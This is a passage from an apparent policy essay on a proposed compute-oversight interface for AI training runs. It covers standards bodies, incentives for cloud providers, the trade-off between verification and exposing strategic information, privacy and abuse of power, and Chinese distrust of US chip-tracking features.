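The standards bodies that work quickly consist largely of the companies that the interface would monitor. DMTF could probably produce a decent record format within a year, but its members would have a strong incentive to make the awkward fields optional. NIST is independent of the companies and could move fast if the White House gave it a deadline, as happened with the Cybersecurity Framework. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China, so a treaty could hardly depend on it, whereas China has a vote in ISO.

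Several bodies could share the work. An industry group could write the data model and reuse the IETF's token for signed evidence, while regulators write the profile of required fields. ISO could adopt the result later, though CIMI failed despite its international status.

### Why a provider would agree

The strongest pressure on providers at the moment comes from the supply of chips. Under the November rule, sellers may be afraid to supply a data centre that will not explain who its customers are. Nvidia has gone further on its own initiative. NDTV Profit reported that it will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Eastland reports that it will also require "neoclouds", specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Commercial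 pressure could therefore make Nvidia's own interface the common one for small overseas providers before any standards body produces one.

This pressure matters most for the operators of the largest training runs, but it is weakest on them because they could most easily do without Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 per cent, from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025.

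Those companies would need a different reason, and the best one available is probably legal protection. The Great American AI Act draft would renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability, privacy and antitrust claims when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents. Providers that share usage records would want the same protection. A law could grant it to any provider whose interface passes a conformance test, and treat passing as proof that the provider has met its duty to keep records. A shared interface would also save money for a provider that works in several jurisdictions, because it would not have to build a separate system for each new law. Such a provider may already need a count in TPP for Washington and a customer's count in FLOP for Brussels.

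### More assurance, more exposure

The most serious objection to the interface is that it might reveal too much intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks, a US publication on defence and foreign policy, begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections provided assurance because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

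The article applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their utilisation and their network traffic. The answers would also show how fast the monitored country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. In the article's words, "Every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information." But withholding information leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections.

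Some weapons are easier to check than others. The article cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are large and don't move, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI clusters fall in between because they are large industrial sites, but the same chips may serve customers and the military on the same day.

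Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter shows how hard it is to detect training without revealing details of the model. To detect training, the meter must take readings often enough that it also records how long each training step lasts. A rival who knew roughly how many chips were running could then estimate the computing in each step, which is a clue to the model's size. Taking readings much less often would prevent this, but the meter could no longer detect training.

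Answers that look harmless can also reveal a lot. Suppose the interface only reports whether a run's total compute is above a threshold the verifier chooses. Each answer can halve the range of possible totals, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this. But if the verifier asks every day, it still learns the date each run passed the threshold, and a few such dates show how often the company trains. If it asks once a quarter, it learns much less, and a run could begin and end between two questions.

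The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The system itself should separate the answer from the secrets, so that secrecy doesn't depend on inspectors promising to ignore what they have no right to know. The inspected side should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Zero-knowledge proofs and the hashing device for network traffic are both attempts at this, and a sealed power meter could report only "training" or "not training". The article calls it conjecture whether such methods would withstand a hostile state. It also warns that a country has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could infer from data stored today.

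This objection is strong for a treaty between rivals but much weaker for a regulator overseeing domestic companies, because the state is not trying to build the next model before they do. Companies would still worry about leaks and about officials who later join a competitor. In both settings, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. A rule could, for instance, allow 2 per cent of chip-hours to go unexplained. Engineers can calculate what a cheat could do with that 2 per cent, but choosing the figure is a political decision, as it was in 1963.

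### Surveillance and concentrated power

CDT also objected to the amount of personal data involved in the 2024 proposal. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP address used for every login, and keep them for a long time. CDT thought this might conflict with European data protection law.

The usage records needed for compute oversight list companies and chips, and a high threshold keeps most customers out of them. Identity checks are harder to limit, because a data centre operator cannot know which customers have Chinese owners without investigating who owns them. The November rule therefore pushes operators to check everyone. Limiting the checks to customers who rent a few hundred chips or more would exempt nearly all individuals and small businesses. A law should also forbid agencies from using the records for other purposes, particularly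 if the results of the checks go to intelligence services, as in the January draft.

The worry about concentrated power is that a government could use the interface against companies it dislikes. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

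Supporters of an interface can point out that the administration needed no new technology to do this. A statute that named the grounds for a stop order, made the order expire and let the developer appeal would have constrained officials more than the improvised order did. That is a good argument for writing the law before building the controls. The danger would remain, though, because a working stop command would let officials stop training runs as well as released models, and a future government could amend the safeguards. Officials could also abuse their access to compute data, for example by passing a company's totals to a favoured competitor. It would help to have a regulator separate from the ministries that promote or buy AI, and to publish a count of the orders and data requests it makes.

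### Chinese distrust

China's suspicion of American chips predates these rules. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors. The case for suspicion has since become stronger. The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on exported chips, and Nvidia advertises Fleet Intelligence as a tool for US government audits, so a Chinese official would be right to believe that this tool serves the American government.

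A treaty could avoid those features by relying on power sensors and network splitters, which each side can inspect. Chinese companies are also willing to share technical formats, since engineers from Alibaba and Huawei have contributed to Redfish.

The harder problem is that Beijing would expect Washington to use any data China handed over to cut Chinese companies off from computing, as the November rule does with information about customers. An agreement could forbid either side to use treaty records for export controls, but China would have no way to check that American officials were not drawing on what they had read.
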